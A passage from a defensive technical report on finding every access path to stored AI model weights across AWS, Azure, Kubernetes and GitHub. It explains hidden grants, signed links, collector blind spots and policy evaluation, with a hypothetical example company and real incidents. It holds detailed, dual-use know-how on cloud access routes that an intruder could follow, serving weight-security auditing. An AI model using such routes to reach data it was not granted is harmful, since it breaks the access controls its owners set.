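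Container registries can also have policies above the level of the individual resource. A registry stores container images (packages of software and files), which may include a model's weights. In AWS's ECR, each repository of images can have its own policy, and a separate registry policy covers all of an account's repositories in a Region. Grzelak set a registry policy and then requested the policy on a repository. ECR correctly returned no policy for the repository, so anyone who checked only there would have missed the registry policy.

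According to AWS's *Private registry permissions in Amazon ECR*, version 1 of the registry policy enforces only a few permissions, such as copying images between registries, while version 2, now the default, includes all ECR permissions. An AWS guide uses a version 2 policy to let a second account upload and download images. A collector written for version 1 might reasonably have ignored the registry policy when looking for who can download images, but it could now miss access granted there.

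### Services that lend their own access

Lake Formation, an AWS service that controls access to tables of data, can let someone outside a company read data from the company's bucket even if the bucket has no bucket policy. The company first registers the bucket with Lake Formation, along with a role that can read it. It then grants the outsider permission on a table stored as files in the bucket. When the outsider queries the table, Lake Formation gives the query engine temporary credentials from the registered role, and the engine uses them to read the files.

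Grzelak tested this with a role in another account whose only S3 permission was for its own query results. S3 denied the role's direct request for a file, but a query from the same role returned the file's contents, even though the bucket still had no policy. A permission graph could correctly show that the registered role can read the bucket and still have no edge from the outside role to the registered role or the bucket.

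Developers don't normally store weights as tables, so Lake Formation is more likely to expose training data or evaluation results. Its permission list is still worth reading if the company has registered a weights bucket. A grant that refers to tags instead of a named table also covers tables that receive those tags later. The list shows whether the company has allowed a recipient to grant access to others, but not whom the recipient has let in.

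S3 Access Grants works in a similar way and applies to files of any kind, so it is more relevant to weights. An administrator links a user, a role or a group in the company's directory to part of a bucket, and S3 gives that person or program temporary credentials from a registered role. These grants are also missing from the bucket policy. Plerion's list includes the policy on an Access Grants instance, which holds the grants, but a collector has to request the individual grants separately.

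The table shows which read call returns each record and how readable that record is. AWS stores most of these records by Region, so the collector has to repeat the calls in every Region where the company has resources.

| Record | Read that returns it | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket policy | GetBucketPolicy for each bucket | Must know the bucket |
| Policy on an access point in the same account | ListAccessPoints, then GetAccessPointPolicy for each | Must know the access point |
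| Policy on an access point in another account | The same reads, from that account | Other party only |
| S3 Access Grants | ListAccessGrants | Listable |
| Object ACL | GetObjectAcl for each object, or an S3 Inventory report with the ACL field | Must know the object |
| Public ACL that S3 is ignoring | None; CloudTrail may have the original change | No API |
| Key policy | GetKeyPolicy for each key | Must know the key |
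| KMS grant | ListGrants for each key | Must know the key |
| Snapshot sharing list | DescribeSnapshotAttribute for each snapshot | Must know the snapshot |
| Machine image sharing list | DescribeImageAttribute for each image | Must know the image |
| RAM share | GetResourceShares and GetResourceShareAssociations, plus the permission on each share | Listable |
| ECR registry policy | GetRegistryPolicy | Listable |
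| Lake Formation permission | ListPermissions in Lake Formation | Listable |

### Why an empty answer is ambiguous

A request for a resource's policy can return "none" because nobody outside has access, because the service doesn't use policies for that resource, or because the grant is in another record. The response doesn't distinguish between these cases. Scanning more resources doesn't help if the collector makes only this request for each one.

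RAM has a request meant to return the policies it generates for shared resources. Grzelak ran it on every type of shared resource in his test account and got four kinds of result: a full policy, an empty document, an empty list, and an error from the service that owned the resource. Only the full policy showed that the resource was shared, and it appeared only while a principal was active in the share.

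The request a collector uses can also determine whether a grant appears. Grzelak shared a snapshot from Redshift Serverless, a database service, with an outside account. A request for that snapshot returned the account's number, but a request for all snapshots left out that field. Collectors tend to request all items at once because it takes fewer calls.

AWS's documentation doesn't always help. Its page on auditing Lake Formation grants recommends an operation that AWS's own policy checker reports as nonexistent. The page also suggests looking for extra entries in a list of policies, but that list stayed empty after Grzelak made a grant to another account.

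A collector can make these answers less ambiguous by storing the result of each read separately. For every weight store, the output should show whether the service returned a grant, returned nothing, denied the request or was never queried.

Grzelak concludes that nobody can prove from inside their own AWS account that outsiders have no access. That seems right for a whole account, because many services can share resources and many of the records belong to the other party. A single bucket is easier to check. If it has ACLs turned off and delegates nothing to access points in other accounts, its owner can read the records of most of the remaining control-plane grants.

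### A KMS grant and a bucket policy in the example estate

Suppose the example company once hired an outside firm to test a model before release. The firm's staff used a review role in the firm's own AWS account. To let them download the weights, an engineer added the review role to the bucket policy and created a KMS grant that allowed the role to decrypt with the weights key. The contract has ended, but the bucket policy entry and the grant are still in place.

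A collector that reads only identity policies in the company's three accounts will find no mention of the firm. Reading the key policy doesn't help, because the grant didn't change it. The bucket policy names the review role, so an analyst who sees it may investigate. But if the analyst then checks only the key policy, they will probably conclude that the firm can't decrypt the files and S3 would refuse the download.

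| Read | What it returns | What the analyst can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policies in the company's accounts | No mention of the firm | None of the company's own identity policies involves the firm |
| Key policy for the weights key | No mention of the firm | The key policy gives the firm no access |
| Bucket policy for the weights bucket | The review role may read files | The firm can read the weights if it can also use the key |
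| Grants on the weights key | The review role may decrypt | The company has allowed everything the firm needs |

The firm's own policies must also let the review role read the bucket. The company can't check those policies, and the firm could change them at any time, so the company should assume they allow the access.

A complete graph would have an edge from the review role to the bucket and another to the key. AWSHound handles keys only within one account, so its graph would lack the second edge even if the tool had read the grant. The defender has to request the grants on the weights key separately and look for the review role among the grantees.

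The collector's request to read a key's grants can fail. According to AWS, permission to read them comes from the key policy, and a strict policy might not give it to the collector's role. If KMS refuses the request, the defender still doesn't know whether the firm can decrypt the weights, and the graph should record the key's grants as unread.

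## Access granted inside the data service or carried by a key or link

KMS grants are awkward to find, but a collector with the right permissions can request them from the control plane. Other access to stored weights appears in no control-plane record. Some of it comes from rules that a data service keeps alongside its files, which a collector can read only if the company grants it data-plane access. The rest comes from bearer credentials, such as account keys and signed links. Usually nobody can list the signed links that exist, whatever permissions they have.

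Azure Storage has both kinds, and in the example estate it holds the evaluation team's copy of the weights.

### Actions and DataActions in an Azure role

An Azure role definition lists control-plane and data-plane permissions separately. According to Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions*, the Actions list covers control-plane operations, such as deleting a blob container, and the DataActions list covers operations on the contents, such as reading a blob. NotActions and NotDataActions subtract operations from those lists.

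NotActions subtracts operations only from the role that contains it. If a second role grants an operation that the first one leaves out, the principal can perform it. A collector that treated NotActions as a deny would miss that access.

The Contributor role has a wildcard in Actions, with a few exclusions, and nothing in DataActions. Someone with this role on the evaluation storage account can delete the container that holds the weights, but cannot read a blob in it when signed in as themselves. The Storage Blob Data Reader role allows this because its DataActions list includes the read permission. Azure originally had no role-based control over data operations. When Microsoft added that control, it created the separate lists so that people who already had wildcard roles would not gain access to data.

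Role definitions and assignments are both control-plane records, so a collector can work out who has data access through a role.

### Access lists on Data Lake files

Data Lake Storage Gen2 is Azure blob storage with a hierarchical namespace, which arranges files in real directories. Each file and directory has its own access control list, as Microsoft's *Access control lists (ACLs) in Azure Data Lake Storage Gen2* explains. These lists can give a user, group or managed identity access that no role gives them.

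Microsoft's *Access control model in Azure Data Lake Storage* sets out the order in which Azure checks a request from a signed-in principal:

1. Azure looks for a role assignment that permits the operation. If it finds one with no conditions attached, it grants access.
2. If the assignment has conditions, Azure compares them with the request and grants access if they all match.
3. If no role has granted access by this point, Azure checks the access lists, and it refuses the request only if they don't permit it either.

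An access list can therefore add to what a role grants but never reduce it. If a role's condition doesn't match, Azure checks the access lists rather than refusing the request. Suppose a contractor's role lets them read only blobs with the tag "benchmark", and the weights don't have that tag. A collector that evaluated the role and its condition correctly would find no access, but the contractor could still read the weights if the access lists allowed it.

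An access list can also let a principal read a file without any role. The principal needs execute permission on every directory above the file, starting with the container's root, and read permission on the file itself. AzureHound has no role assignment to find in this case, so adding storage nodes to BloodHound wouldn't reveal the access. Microsoft recommends putting groups in access lists instead of individuals. If the evaluation team did this, AzureHound would record who belongs to the group but not that the group can read the weights.

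To look for this access, the defender first checks whether the storage account has a hierarchical namespace, because an account without one has no access lists. If the account has one, the defender has to read the access list on each weights file and on every directory above it. A list holds at most 32 entries, so most of the work comes from the number of files.

These reads go through the data plane, and a company may not want its collector to be able to download weights. Azure can separate permission to get a file's access list from permission to read its contents, at least on a signed link. In Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the Execute permission covers the access list, and reading the contents requires a different permission.

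### File permissions on the training cluster

Jobs in the example estate's training account save weights to a shared file system, where POSIX permissions, the standard scheme on Unix-like systems, usually control access. Each file has an owner and a group, with separate permissions for the owner, the group and everyone else. AWS's control plane returns details of the file system as a whole, such as its size, encryption and network settings, but not the owner or permissions of individual files.

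The earlier workaround represented the file system in the graph by the servers that mount it. This can produce false edges. If two engineers can run commands on the same server, the graph shows them with the same access to the saved weights, even if the file permissions let only one of them open the weights.

It can also cause missing edges. Unless the company adds a policy, Amazon EFS, one of AWS's shared file systems, gives full access to any machine that can reach it over the network, with no AWS permission needed to mount it. POSIX permissions then decide which files each user may open. To find out which machines could mount the file system, a defender needs the network rules, which AWSHound does not collect. SpecterOps lists security group rules (AWS's firewall rules for individual machines) and route tables among the things its server collector leaves out.

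File servers often accept the user number that the client machine reports, so file permissions are only as reliable as the company's control over the machines that can mount the file system. The defender needs a list of those machines and their administrators, along with the permissions on the directories that hold weights.

### Kubernetes roles that lead to a cloud identity

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of servers, called nodes, and has its own permission system. Its roles define who may start workloads and in which namespace, a named division of the cluster. Each workload runs as a service account, an identity that belongs to the cluster, not the cloud provider.

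In EKS, AWS's Kubernetes service, a workload can get an AWS role in three ways:

- With IAM roles for service accounts (IRSA), the AWS role's trust policy accepts identities issued by the cluster and usually names one service account.
- With Pod Identity, EKS stores an association between a service account and an AWS role.
- A workload may also be able to use the role of the node it runs on, unless the cluster's settings prevent this.

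AWSHound reads the AWS side of these arrangements. It collects the Pod Identity associations and infers IRSA links from the cluster's issuer and the role's trust policy, including its conditions. It never connects to the cluster, so its graph lacks the cluster's service accounts and internal roles.

Suppose the training cluster runs on EKS. A job that uploads finished weights uses a service account linked to an AWS role that can read the weights bucket. A data engineer's AWS role only lets her connect to the cluster, but a Kubernetes role inside the cluster lets her start workloads in the upload job's namespace. Kubernetes normally lets anyone who can start a workload choose any service account in the same namespace, so she can run a workload with access to the weights. AWSHound would show that the upload role is available to the cluster, but not that the engineer can use it.

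Some of the cluster's permissions are visible from AWS. EKS access entries admit AWS principals to a cluster, and AWSHound collects these entries and the AWS-defined access policies attached to them. But an entry can also place a principal in a Kubernetes group, whose permissions are stored in the cluster. If the engineer's permissions come from such a group, AWSHound records that she can enter the cluster but not what she can do there.

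The inference can also produce a false edge. An AWS role may still trust a service account that an administrator has deleted, and no workload can then use the role until someone creates a service account with the same name. To correct both kinds of error, the defender has to read the service accounts, roles and role bindings (which assign the roles) from the Kubernetes API.

### Roles that can fetch a storage account key

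All the rules so far apply to a principal with an identity. An Azure storage account also has two account keys, and a request made with either key involves no identity. Microsoft describes this as "super-user" access, since it covers every operation on all the data in the account. Role assignments, their conditions and access lists do not restrict it.

The security company Tenable points out that fetching these keys is a control-plane action, even though the keys give access to the data. The wildcard in Contributor's Actions list includes that action, so a Contributor who can't read a blob under their own identity can fetch a key and read it with the key. Owner and Storage Account Contributor can also fetch the keys, but Reader can't.

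Rules that consider only DataActions miss access to data through keys. Azure Lighthouse, for example, lets a service provider manage its customers' Azure resources. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that Lighthouse bars roles with DataActions, which in principle limits the provider to the control plane. The Contributor role meets this rule because it has no DataActions, but it can still fetch the keys.

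If an account accepts its keys, the graph should have an edge to the data from every principal whose role includes the key-fetching action. A collector can draw these edges from role assignments and role definitions, including custom ones, without fetching the keys.

It can't show who already has a copy of a key, though. Suppose an engineer in the example estate stored the evaluation account's key in AWS's Parameter Store so that a job in the training account could download test results. AWSHound shows who can read that parameter but doesn't request its value, and AzureHound doesn't read AWS, so neither graph connects the parameter to the Azure storage account. Anyone who can read and decrypt the parameter therefore has a route to the evaluation weights that searching the graphs won't reveal.

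The same thing can happen within Azure. SpecterOps designed AzureHound to read who has access to a key vault but not the secrets inside. That limit is sensible for a program that reads a whole cloud environment, but the defender has to find out separately which stored secrets give access to a weight store.

### How Azure's signed links work

Someone who has an account key can use it to make a shared access signature (SAS), a signed link that gives access to part of the account. The link itself contains the terms of access, including the resource, the permitted operations and the expiry time. The maker computes a signature from these terms and the key:

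signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, terms)

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. When somebody uses the link, Azure recomputes the signature with its own copy of the key and accepts the request if the signatures match and the link's terms permit it. Changing the expiry date or the permissions would require a new signature, so a holder without the key can't change either.

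The link's maker can do this calculation on their own computer. Azure receives no request when they make the link and stores no record of it, so it can check a link someone presents but can't list existing links. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, warns that a storage account that appears private may therefore be widely exposed.

Wiz found such a link in June 2023. Microsoft's AI researchers had used it to share training data for image recognition, but it gave access to 38 terabytes of files. Fortune (2023) reported that these included private keys, passwords and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Microsoft said that the link exposed no customer data. The link would have worked until 2051, and it would not have appeared in even a perfect record of the account's role assignments.

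Azure has three types of SAS. An account SAS can cover several storage services, such as blobs and file shares, and a service SAS covers one. Both use the account key. The third type, a user delegation SAS, uses a temporary key that Azure issues to a signed-in principal. The type determines how long a link can last and how a defender can revoke it.

| Link | Longest life | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|
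| Account SAS | No imposed limit | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS without a stored access policy | No imposed limit | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS with a stored access policy | Set in the policy or the link | Change or delete the policy, or replace the account key |
| User delegation SAS | Seven days | Revoke the signer's delegation keys, or remove the role that gives the signer access |

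Replacing an account key invalidates every link made with it. It also breaks every application that uses the key, as Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* warns, so companies have a reason to delay the replacement. A stored access policy, a record on the container that a service SAS can refer to, avoids this problem because changing it affects only the links that refer to it. The defender can read these policies, but they don't show how many links refer to them or who has those links.

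A user delegation SAS limits the damage further, because its holder gets only the permissions that the link grants and the signer also has. For example, a signer whose only role is Contributor can request a delegation key, but their link can't read a blob because they have no data permissions. Azure checks the signer's permissions whenever somebody uses the link, so removing the signer's role disables the link. Microsoft warns of a delay, however, because Azure caches role assignments and delegation keys.

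People who can only read data may still be able to make these links. The Storage Blob Data Reader role lets them request a delegation key, but only if the role is assigned on the storage account or higher. A research assistant with that role on the evaluation container alone couldn't request one unless an administrator also gave them the Storage Blob Delegator role at a higher level. Anyone with a delegation key can make any number of links until the key expires. Each link contains the signer's ID, so a defender who finds one can tell whose permissions it uses.

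### Signed links in S3 and Google Cloud Storage

An S3 presigned URL works much like a user delegation SAS. Any principal with AWS credentials can make one without contacting AWS, and the link carries that principal's permissions. S3 checks those permissions when somebody uses the link, so a link from a principal that can't read the bucket is useless. Removing a principal's access also disables the links it has already made.

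With AWS's current signing method, a presigned URL can last up to seven days. If the signer used temporary credentials, the URL stops working when they expire, even if that is sooner. A session in an AWS role lasts at most 12 hours, so a URL made with the release role in the example estate would last no longer than that. A URL made with a user's permanent access key could last the full seven days.

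CloudTrail doesn't record when someone creates a presigned URL, since AWS receives no request. It records the download only if the company has turned on logging for individual objects. The log entry lists the signer as the principal, but the network address is that of whoever used the link. An investigator who looked only at the principal would conclude that the release role had downloaded the weights as usual.

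Google Cloud Storage also has signed URLs, with a seven-day limit under its current signing method. The signer is normally a Google service account, which, unlike a Kubernetes service account, is a cloud identity that can have permissions on a bucket. A person with no storage permissions of their own can sign as that account if they have its private key or permission to ask Google to sign on its behalf. A graph of Google Cloud permissions therefore needs edges from people to the service accounts they can sign as, and edges from those accounts to buckets.

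Google's audit logs can record a request for Google to sign a link, but only if the customer has turned on that kind of logging. If someone signs a link with a downloaded key instead, there is nothing to log until someone uses the link.

### Does an edge to the key cover the links?

Suppose the graph correctly shows that three administrators can fetch the evaluation account's key. One of them makes a link to the container and gives it to a contractor, who has no edge in the graph. It isn't obvious that the contractor's access counts as a missing edge.

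One could argue that the graph is already complete. The contractor has access only because an administrator passed it on, and the administrator could just as easily have downloaded the weights and sent the files. A permission graph shows which people the company has to trust, and this one includes all three. It isn't meant to track what authorized people do with the data they can read. Also, if unlisted links counted as missing edges, no collector could ever produce a complete graph of a storage account that accepts its keys.

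But Azure would accept the contractor's request today, which is what access normally means. Unlike a copy of the files, a link to the container also opens whatever the team saves there next month. The link can outlast its maker's permissions too. If the administrator who made it left the company in March, a graph built in April would show only the other two people who can fetch the key. The link would still work, so the graph would omit someone the company still has to trust.

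The second argument is stronger for a developer who wants to claim that nobody outside a small group can read the weights. An edge to the key shows who could make a link now, not who already holds one. It can support a claim about who made the existing links only if the company replaced both account keys on a known date and has a record of everyone who could fetch them since. Every working key-signed link must then come from someone in that record, or from someone who got the key from them.

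A collector needs much less history for user delegation SAS and presigned URLs, because they expire within a week and depend on the signer's current permissions. A graph that shows who can read the data and who can sign as those principals will include nearly everyone who could have made a working link, but it won't show who has received one.

If a storage account accepts shared keys, a collector could add a node for unknown link holders and draw an edge from it to the account's data. The edge is false if nobody has made a link, but a false edge is safer than a missing one. In the example estate, a search for paths to the evaluation weights would then always find at least this path, unless the company disabled shared keys on the storage account.

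## Accounts, tenants and fields the collector cannot see

Even if a collector has the code to read a type of record, it also needs permission to read those records in every account and tenant where they exist. Companies sometimes withhold that permission on purpose, because a team restricts access to its own account or a security policy forbids broad read access. More often, the permission is missing because somebody forgot the account.

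When a collector lacks a permission, one of three things happens. In a refusal, the provider returns an error, which the collector can log. In an absence, the request succeeds but the response leaves out resources the collector isn't allowed to list, or the collector never sends a request because nobody configured it to query the account. In an omission, the response includes the resource but some of its fields are empty.

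| Gap | Case in the example estate | Sign in the log | Read that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The weights account doesn't have the collector's role | An error for that account | The same reads, once the role exists |
| Absence | The evaluation subscription is outside the scope of the collector's Azure role | None | The subscriptions on the Azure bill |
| Omission | A group that can read the evaluation weights hides its members | None | The group's members, read with the permission for hidden memberships |

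How a provider handles unreadable objects can determine whether a collector gets an error or an incomplete list. Microsoft Graph used to refuse a request for a group's members if the group contained a type of object that the application couldn't read. Microsoft announced in *Upcoming API changes to return limited information for inaccessible member resources* (2019) that Graph would return partial information instead. One unreadable device no longer blocks the whole list, but the change also removed the error that would have alerted an operator to the gap.

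### Fields that Microsoft Graph leaves empty

Some empty fields have little effect on a permission graph. In Microsoft's example, an application with permission to read only group memberships receives each member's ID and type, and the other properties are null. A collector can still draw the membership edge, because an edge needs only the IDs at its two ends.

To list the members of a group with hidden membership, an application also needs a permission called Member.Read.Hidden, according to Microsoft. Without it, Graph returns null memberships, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to List Hidden Group Memberships with the Graph* explains. AzureHound's recommended permissions don't include this one. If a group with hidden membership had a role on the evaluation team's storage account, AzureHound would record the group and its role, but the group would appear empty, and an analyst might dismiss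 it as a leftover.

The list can also be incomplete for reasons unrelated to the application's permissions. Version 1.0 of this request leaves out the service principals that applications run as, which Microsoft lists as a known issue. A collector using version 1.0 would miss every automated job whose access comes from a group. AzureHound avoids the problem by using the beta version.

### How SpecterOps tested AzureHound's permissions

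SpecterOps used to recommend giving AzureHound broad permissions: Directory.Read.All and RoleManagement.Read.All on Microsoft Graph, the Directory Readers role in Entra ID, and Azure's Reader role across the whole tenant. Some customers' security policies did not allow this, so in work published in June 2026, SpecterOps looked for the narrowest permissions that would let AzureHound collect the same data.

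After cataloguing AzureHound's requests, the researcher created one service principal for each candidate Graph permission. A script then called all 17 Graph endpoints as each service principal and recorded whether Graph accepted the call. The resulting matrix showed which permissions gave access to which endpoints.

The matrix also showed that User.Read.All, a permission to read user profiles, opened the endpoint that describes the organization, although Microsoft doesn't document this. SpecterOps kept the separate organization permission anyway, so that collection wouldn't depend on undocumented behaviour.

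The matrix counted any accepted call as a success, so it could show which calls were refused but not which fields were missing from the responses. User.ReadBasic.All and User.Read.All both allow calls to the users endpoint, but those calls return different properties. Even User.Read.All doesn't give access to the date of a user's last sign-in, which requires a third permission, AuditLog.Read.All. Losing that date wouldn't remove an edge from the graph, but it would make dormant accounts harder for an analyst to spot.

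Azure Resource Manager was simpler to map. Each permission there allows one operation, and SpecterOps reports no permissions that affect individual properties. AzureHound's 17 infrastructure requests need only 16 permissions, because it requests web apps and function apps from the same address.

To check for omissions, the researcher ran complete collections in a test tenant under two service principals, one with the old broad permissions and one with the proposed narrow set. He first decoded each principal's access token to confirm that it carried the intended permissions. AzureHound makes requests in parallel, so the outputs sometimes listed the same records in a different order, and he ignored order when comparing them. He altered one output to check that the comparison would detect a difference. He also compared the logs, with timestamps removed, and the number of objects in each output.

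He repeated the process several times, and the content, logs and counts matched in every clean pair of runs. SpecterOps now recommends eight Graph permissions and a custom Azure role with the 16 read permissions. The Directory Readers role turned out to be unnecessary.

However, neither set of permissions includes Member.Read.Hidden, so both runs would have missed the members of a hidden group and their outputs would still have matched. The comparison also covers only the kinds of object in the test tenant, so a company with a more varied tenant would have to repeat it there.

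Anyone repeating the test should sign in as an application, as SpecterOps did and as Office 365 for IT Pros recommends for any test of Graph access. When a person signs in, Graph's response also depends on that person's roles. A user administrator, for example, can read hidden memberships that the collector can't.

### Subscriptions and tenants outside the collector's scope

AzureHound can't see resources outside the scope of its role, so SpecterOps recommends assigning the role at the Tenant Root Management Group. New subscriptions in the tenant then inherit the assignment, so an administrator doesn't have to remember to assign the role to each one.

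The root group covers a single tenant. If the evaluation team had set up its storage account in a second tenant, perhaps one that came with an acquisition, a root assignment in the main tenant wouldn't reach it. The company would need another service principal and another collection there.

Guest users create a smaller gap. When a company invites a partner's employee into its tenant, AzureHound can read the guest's account and roles. But the employee normally signs in through the partner's tenant, whose administrators can reset the password. The graph would show what the guest can reach in the company's tenant but not who could take over the account.

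### AWS accounts, Regions and ceiling policies

An AWS account can be missing from the results because the collector was denied access or because it never tried to collect that account. When AWSHound collects a whole organization, it tries to assume the same role in every account and logs any failure. If the operator instead gives it a list of accounts, it makes no request for accounts left off the list and so logs no error for them.

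Listing the organization's accounts is safer for a defender who wants to rely on a search that returns no results, but it misses accounts outside that organization. If a researcher opened an AWS account with a company credit card and copied a checkpoint there, the graph would not include that account.

AWSHound can also miss resources because of their Region. Six of its nine collectors, including those for encryption keys and virtual servers, run only in the Regions the operator selects. If the company moved a training run to a new Region because GPUs were available there, the run's servers and keys would be missing until somebody added that Region.

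An ordinary member account normally can't read the ceiling policies (SCPs and RCPs). The collector has to request them from the management account, which controls the organization, or from an account to which the management account has delegated the right to read them. One of the example company's three accounts must be the management account, so the collector can read these policies if its role there includes the permission. In a larger company, a different team often owns the management account and may not give a security tool access. If the collector can't read the policies, the only resulting errors are false edges.

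A collector with partial read permissions can also miss permissions within a single account. In *SkyEye*, Nguyen, Ho and To (2025) argue that tools that list permissions using one principal's credentials produce false negatives, because there may be no single principal that can read the whole configuration. They say that running such a tool separately under several principals doesn't solve this unless the tool combines what each of them can read. They write mainly for penetration testers, who have to work with whatever credentials they obtain, whereas a company can give its collector the missing permissions.

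### Trust between accounts, read from one side

The build role and the release role in the example estate belong to different accounts. A collector that can read only one of those accounts sees only half of what determines whether the build role can assume the release role.

| Accounts the collector can read | What it finds | What it can't determine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights account only | The release role trusts the build role | Whether the build role may assume it, and who can use the build role |
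| Tooling account only | The build role may assume the release role | Whether the release role accepts it, and what the release role can read |
| Both | Both policies | Nothing about this step, apart from conditions that depend on the request |

If AWSHound couldn't read the tooling account, a search for paths to the release role would miss the build role, even though the release role's trust policy names it. The AWS_Trusts edge would still appear because it needs only the trust policy, but path search ignores that edge. SpecterOps keeps it so analysts can find roles that trust an outside account, whether or not anyone can currently use them.

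A defender can query this edge for every role that can read a weight store. If a trusted principal is in an account the collector hasn't read, the defender should treat the path as open until somebody reads that account's permissions. Some trust policies name a whole account instead of a single role, so that account's administrators decide which of their users may assume the defender's role. If the account belongs to a partner, the defender can't see that decision and has to assume that anyone there might have access.

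### Paths that start outside the cloud provider

Many companies let a code repository assume a cloud role so that automated jobs can build and release software without a permanent key. The usual method is OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. GitHub issues a running job a signed token that identifies the job's repository and usually its branch or environment. AWS checks the signature, compares those details with the role's trust policy and, if they match, gives the job temporary credentials.

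An example AWS policy in GitHub's documentation uses a wildcard to accept any job whose identity begins with the name of a particular repository, so it covers every branch. The policy doesn't name the people who can change the repository's code and jobs, because that access is managed in GitHub. A collector can read the policy from AWS, but it can find out who has that access only from GitHub.

Suppose the build role in the example estate accepts jobs from the company's release repository, and employees sign in to GitHub through an identity provider such as Okta. The path to the weights is then longer than the one in the AWS graph:

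Okta account → GitHub user → release repository → build role → release role → weights bucket

An engineer at the start of this path may have no AWS identity. AWSHound would show that the build role trusts GitHub, but it has no nodes for the engineer or the repository, so a search for everyone who can reach the build role would leave the engineer out.

SpecterOps (2026) reports finding a path like this at a client, where any employee with an account created through Okta could take over important GitHub repositories and, from there, assume highly privileged AWS roles. The report comes from a sales document and gives no details an outsider could check. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) recounts a real intrusion that Google described. Intruders who controlled a GitHub account found a second access token stored as a GitHub secret. They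 used it to compromise an AWS role that trusted GitHub, which gave them access to the victim's production environment.

### How BloodHound connects GitHub to AWS and Azure

SpecterOps released a GitHub extension for BloodHound in March 2026, along with extensions for Okta and for Jamf, which companies use to manage Macs. The GitHub extension adds nodes for users, repositories, branches, jobs and secrets, and joins them to the identity provider on one side and the cloud on the other. In the example estate, these edges would form the first part of the path:

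| From | To | Edge | What the edge means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okta account | GitHub user | GH_SyncedTo | The company's sign-in system links the two |
| GitHub user | Role in the repository | GH_HasRole | The user holds that role |
| Role in the repository | Branch | GH_CanWriteBranch | The role can change the branch, after allowing for protection rules and exceptions |
| Branch | AWS build role | GH_CanAssumeIdentity | A job on the branch can get credentials for the cloud role |

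BloodHound's path search follows all four edges. The last one crosses from one provider to another, and SpecterOps' *GH_CanAssumeIdentity* explains that it can start from a whole repository, a branch or a deployment environment, depending on what the cloud role accepts. On Azure, the edge leads to a federated credential, the record of which outside jobs an Azure identity trusts.

The connection to AWS needs a check before anyone relies on it. The node for an AWS role is named AWSRole in the GitHub extension's documentation but AWS_Role in AWSHound. If BloodHound doesn't match the two, a path from GitHub would stop at the build role, because the edges leading onward would belong to a separate copy of the node. A defender can test this by loading both sets of data and searching for a known path from the release repository to the release role.

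AzureHound requests the federated credentials of applications, but none of its 17 infrastructure requests covers those of user-assigned managed identities. If a GitHub job uploads test results as a managed identity, the defender has to read that identity's federated credentials separately.

During GitHub collection, an expired token or a missing permission produces an error. However, according to SpecterOps, if the operator leaves out an optional token from an owner of the GitHub enterprise account, collection continues without enterprise sign-in data or self-hosted runners (the company's own machines that run GitHub jobs). The GitHub part of the graph would look complete, but the edge from the Okta account could be missing. A token that covers only selected repositories would leave out the others. SpecterOps' *Overview* of the extension also notes that the company's research on GitHub attack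 paths is still under way, so some kinds of access may not have an edge yet.

Other outside services may have no collector. Suppose the example company rents extra GPUs from a specialist host, and the training jobs there upload checkpoints to AWS. The AWS configuration would show a user with a permanent access key, or a role that trusts the host's tokens. It wouldn't show who can log in to the rented machines and use those credentials. BloodHound accepts customer-defined nodes and edges, so the company could add the host by hand. It could then draw an edge from each person on the host's access list, though those edges would be only as current as the list.

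### What the collector's own access is worth to an intruder

Giving the collector more access shrinks most of these gaps. But an intruder who steals the collector's credentials gets the same access, and the collector's output shows which identities can be used to reach the weights.

SpecterOps points out that someone who stole AzureHound's identity could learn about attack paths but couldn't change anything, because all its permissions are read-only. SpecterOps recommends the narrow set of permissions but acknowledges that a broad one needs less maintenance. When a new version of AzureHound reads something new, a company with the narrow set has to add the permission, or the new data will be missing. Both sets currently produce the same output, so the broad one is only more convenient. Member.Read.Hidden would be a better use of extra access, at least for a company that gives groups with hidden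 membership any role near its weights.

AWS requires more care because SpecterOps' example command for collecting a whole organization uses OrganizationAccountAccessRole, a role with full administrator permissions. AWS creates this role by default in accounts that a company opens through its organization. AWSHound only reads, but someone who stole credentials for the role could download the weights. The company can avoid this by creating a read-only role that has the same name in every account and giving AWSHound that name instead.

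Some information on GitHub can be read only with a permission that also allows changes. To list the runners registered for a whole enterprise, the collector needs the manage_runners:enterprise permission, which also allows its holder to manage them. SpecterOps says that GitHub offers no read-only equivalent. If the build server in the example estate were one of these runners, the defender would want to know which repositories can send jobs to it, because those jobs could use the build role. But the token needed to find this out would also give an intruder who stole it some control over the runners. An enterprise owner could run this part of the collection occasionally and revoke the token each time.

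Read-only access can also be dangerous. GitHub scans repositories for passwords and tokens committed by mistake, and the collector reads the resulting alerts. SpecterOps includes an edge from an alert to a user when the alert contains that user's working token, and path search follows that edge. The collector doesn't save secret values, but an intruder with its credentials could read the same alerts. The collector's own identity therefore belongs in the graph, with edges to everything its permissions expose.

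The collector's output also needs protection. The GitHub collector writes its results to files on the machine where it runs, and SpecterOps notes that they stay there until somebody deletes them. A graph that joins Okta, GitHub, AWS and Azure is more useful to an intruder than data from any one of them, because it includes the steps between providers. In the example estate, the collector shares the tooling account with the build servers. An intruder who took over that account from a build server could find the release role by reading the finished graph instead of searching for it. Moving the collector and its output to a separate account would prevent this without reducing what the collector can read.

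For a developer protecting weights, giving the collector wide read access to configuration seems worth the risk. With an incomplete graph, the developer may leave a path to the weights open for years, and a thief who gets the graph still has to gain control of an identity on one of its paths. This doesn't justify giving the collector administrator roles or permission to read the weights.

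## Permissions that are read but evaluated wrongly

A collector that has read every policy in every account still has to work out what the policies allow together. AWS publishes rules for this, but they differ between services and have exceptions, and each tool implements them itself. A mistake in implementing a rule affects every principal the rule covers, and the collector's log doesn't show it.

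### The identity side of a request

Each policy allows a set of pairs, where a pair is an action and a resource, such as reading files in the weights bucket. If the resource has no policy of its own, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* gives a principal the pairs in this set:

E = (I ∩ B ∩ S ∩ R) − D

- I is everything that the principal's identity policies allow, including policies inherited from groups.
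- B is what the principal's permissions boundary permits.
- S is what the SCPs on the principal's account permit.
- R is what the RCPs on the resource's account permit.
- D is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

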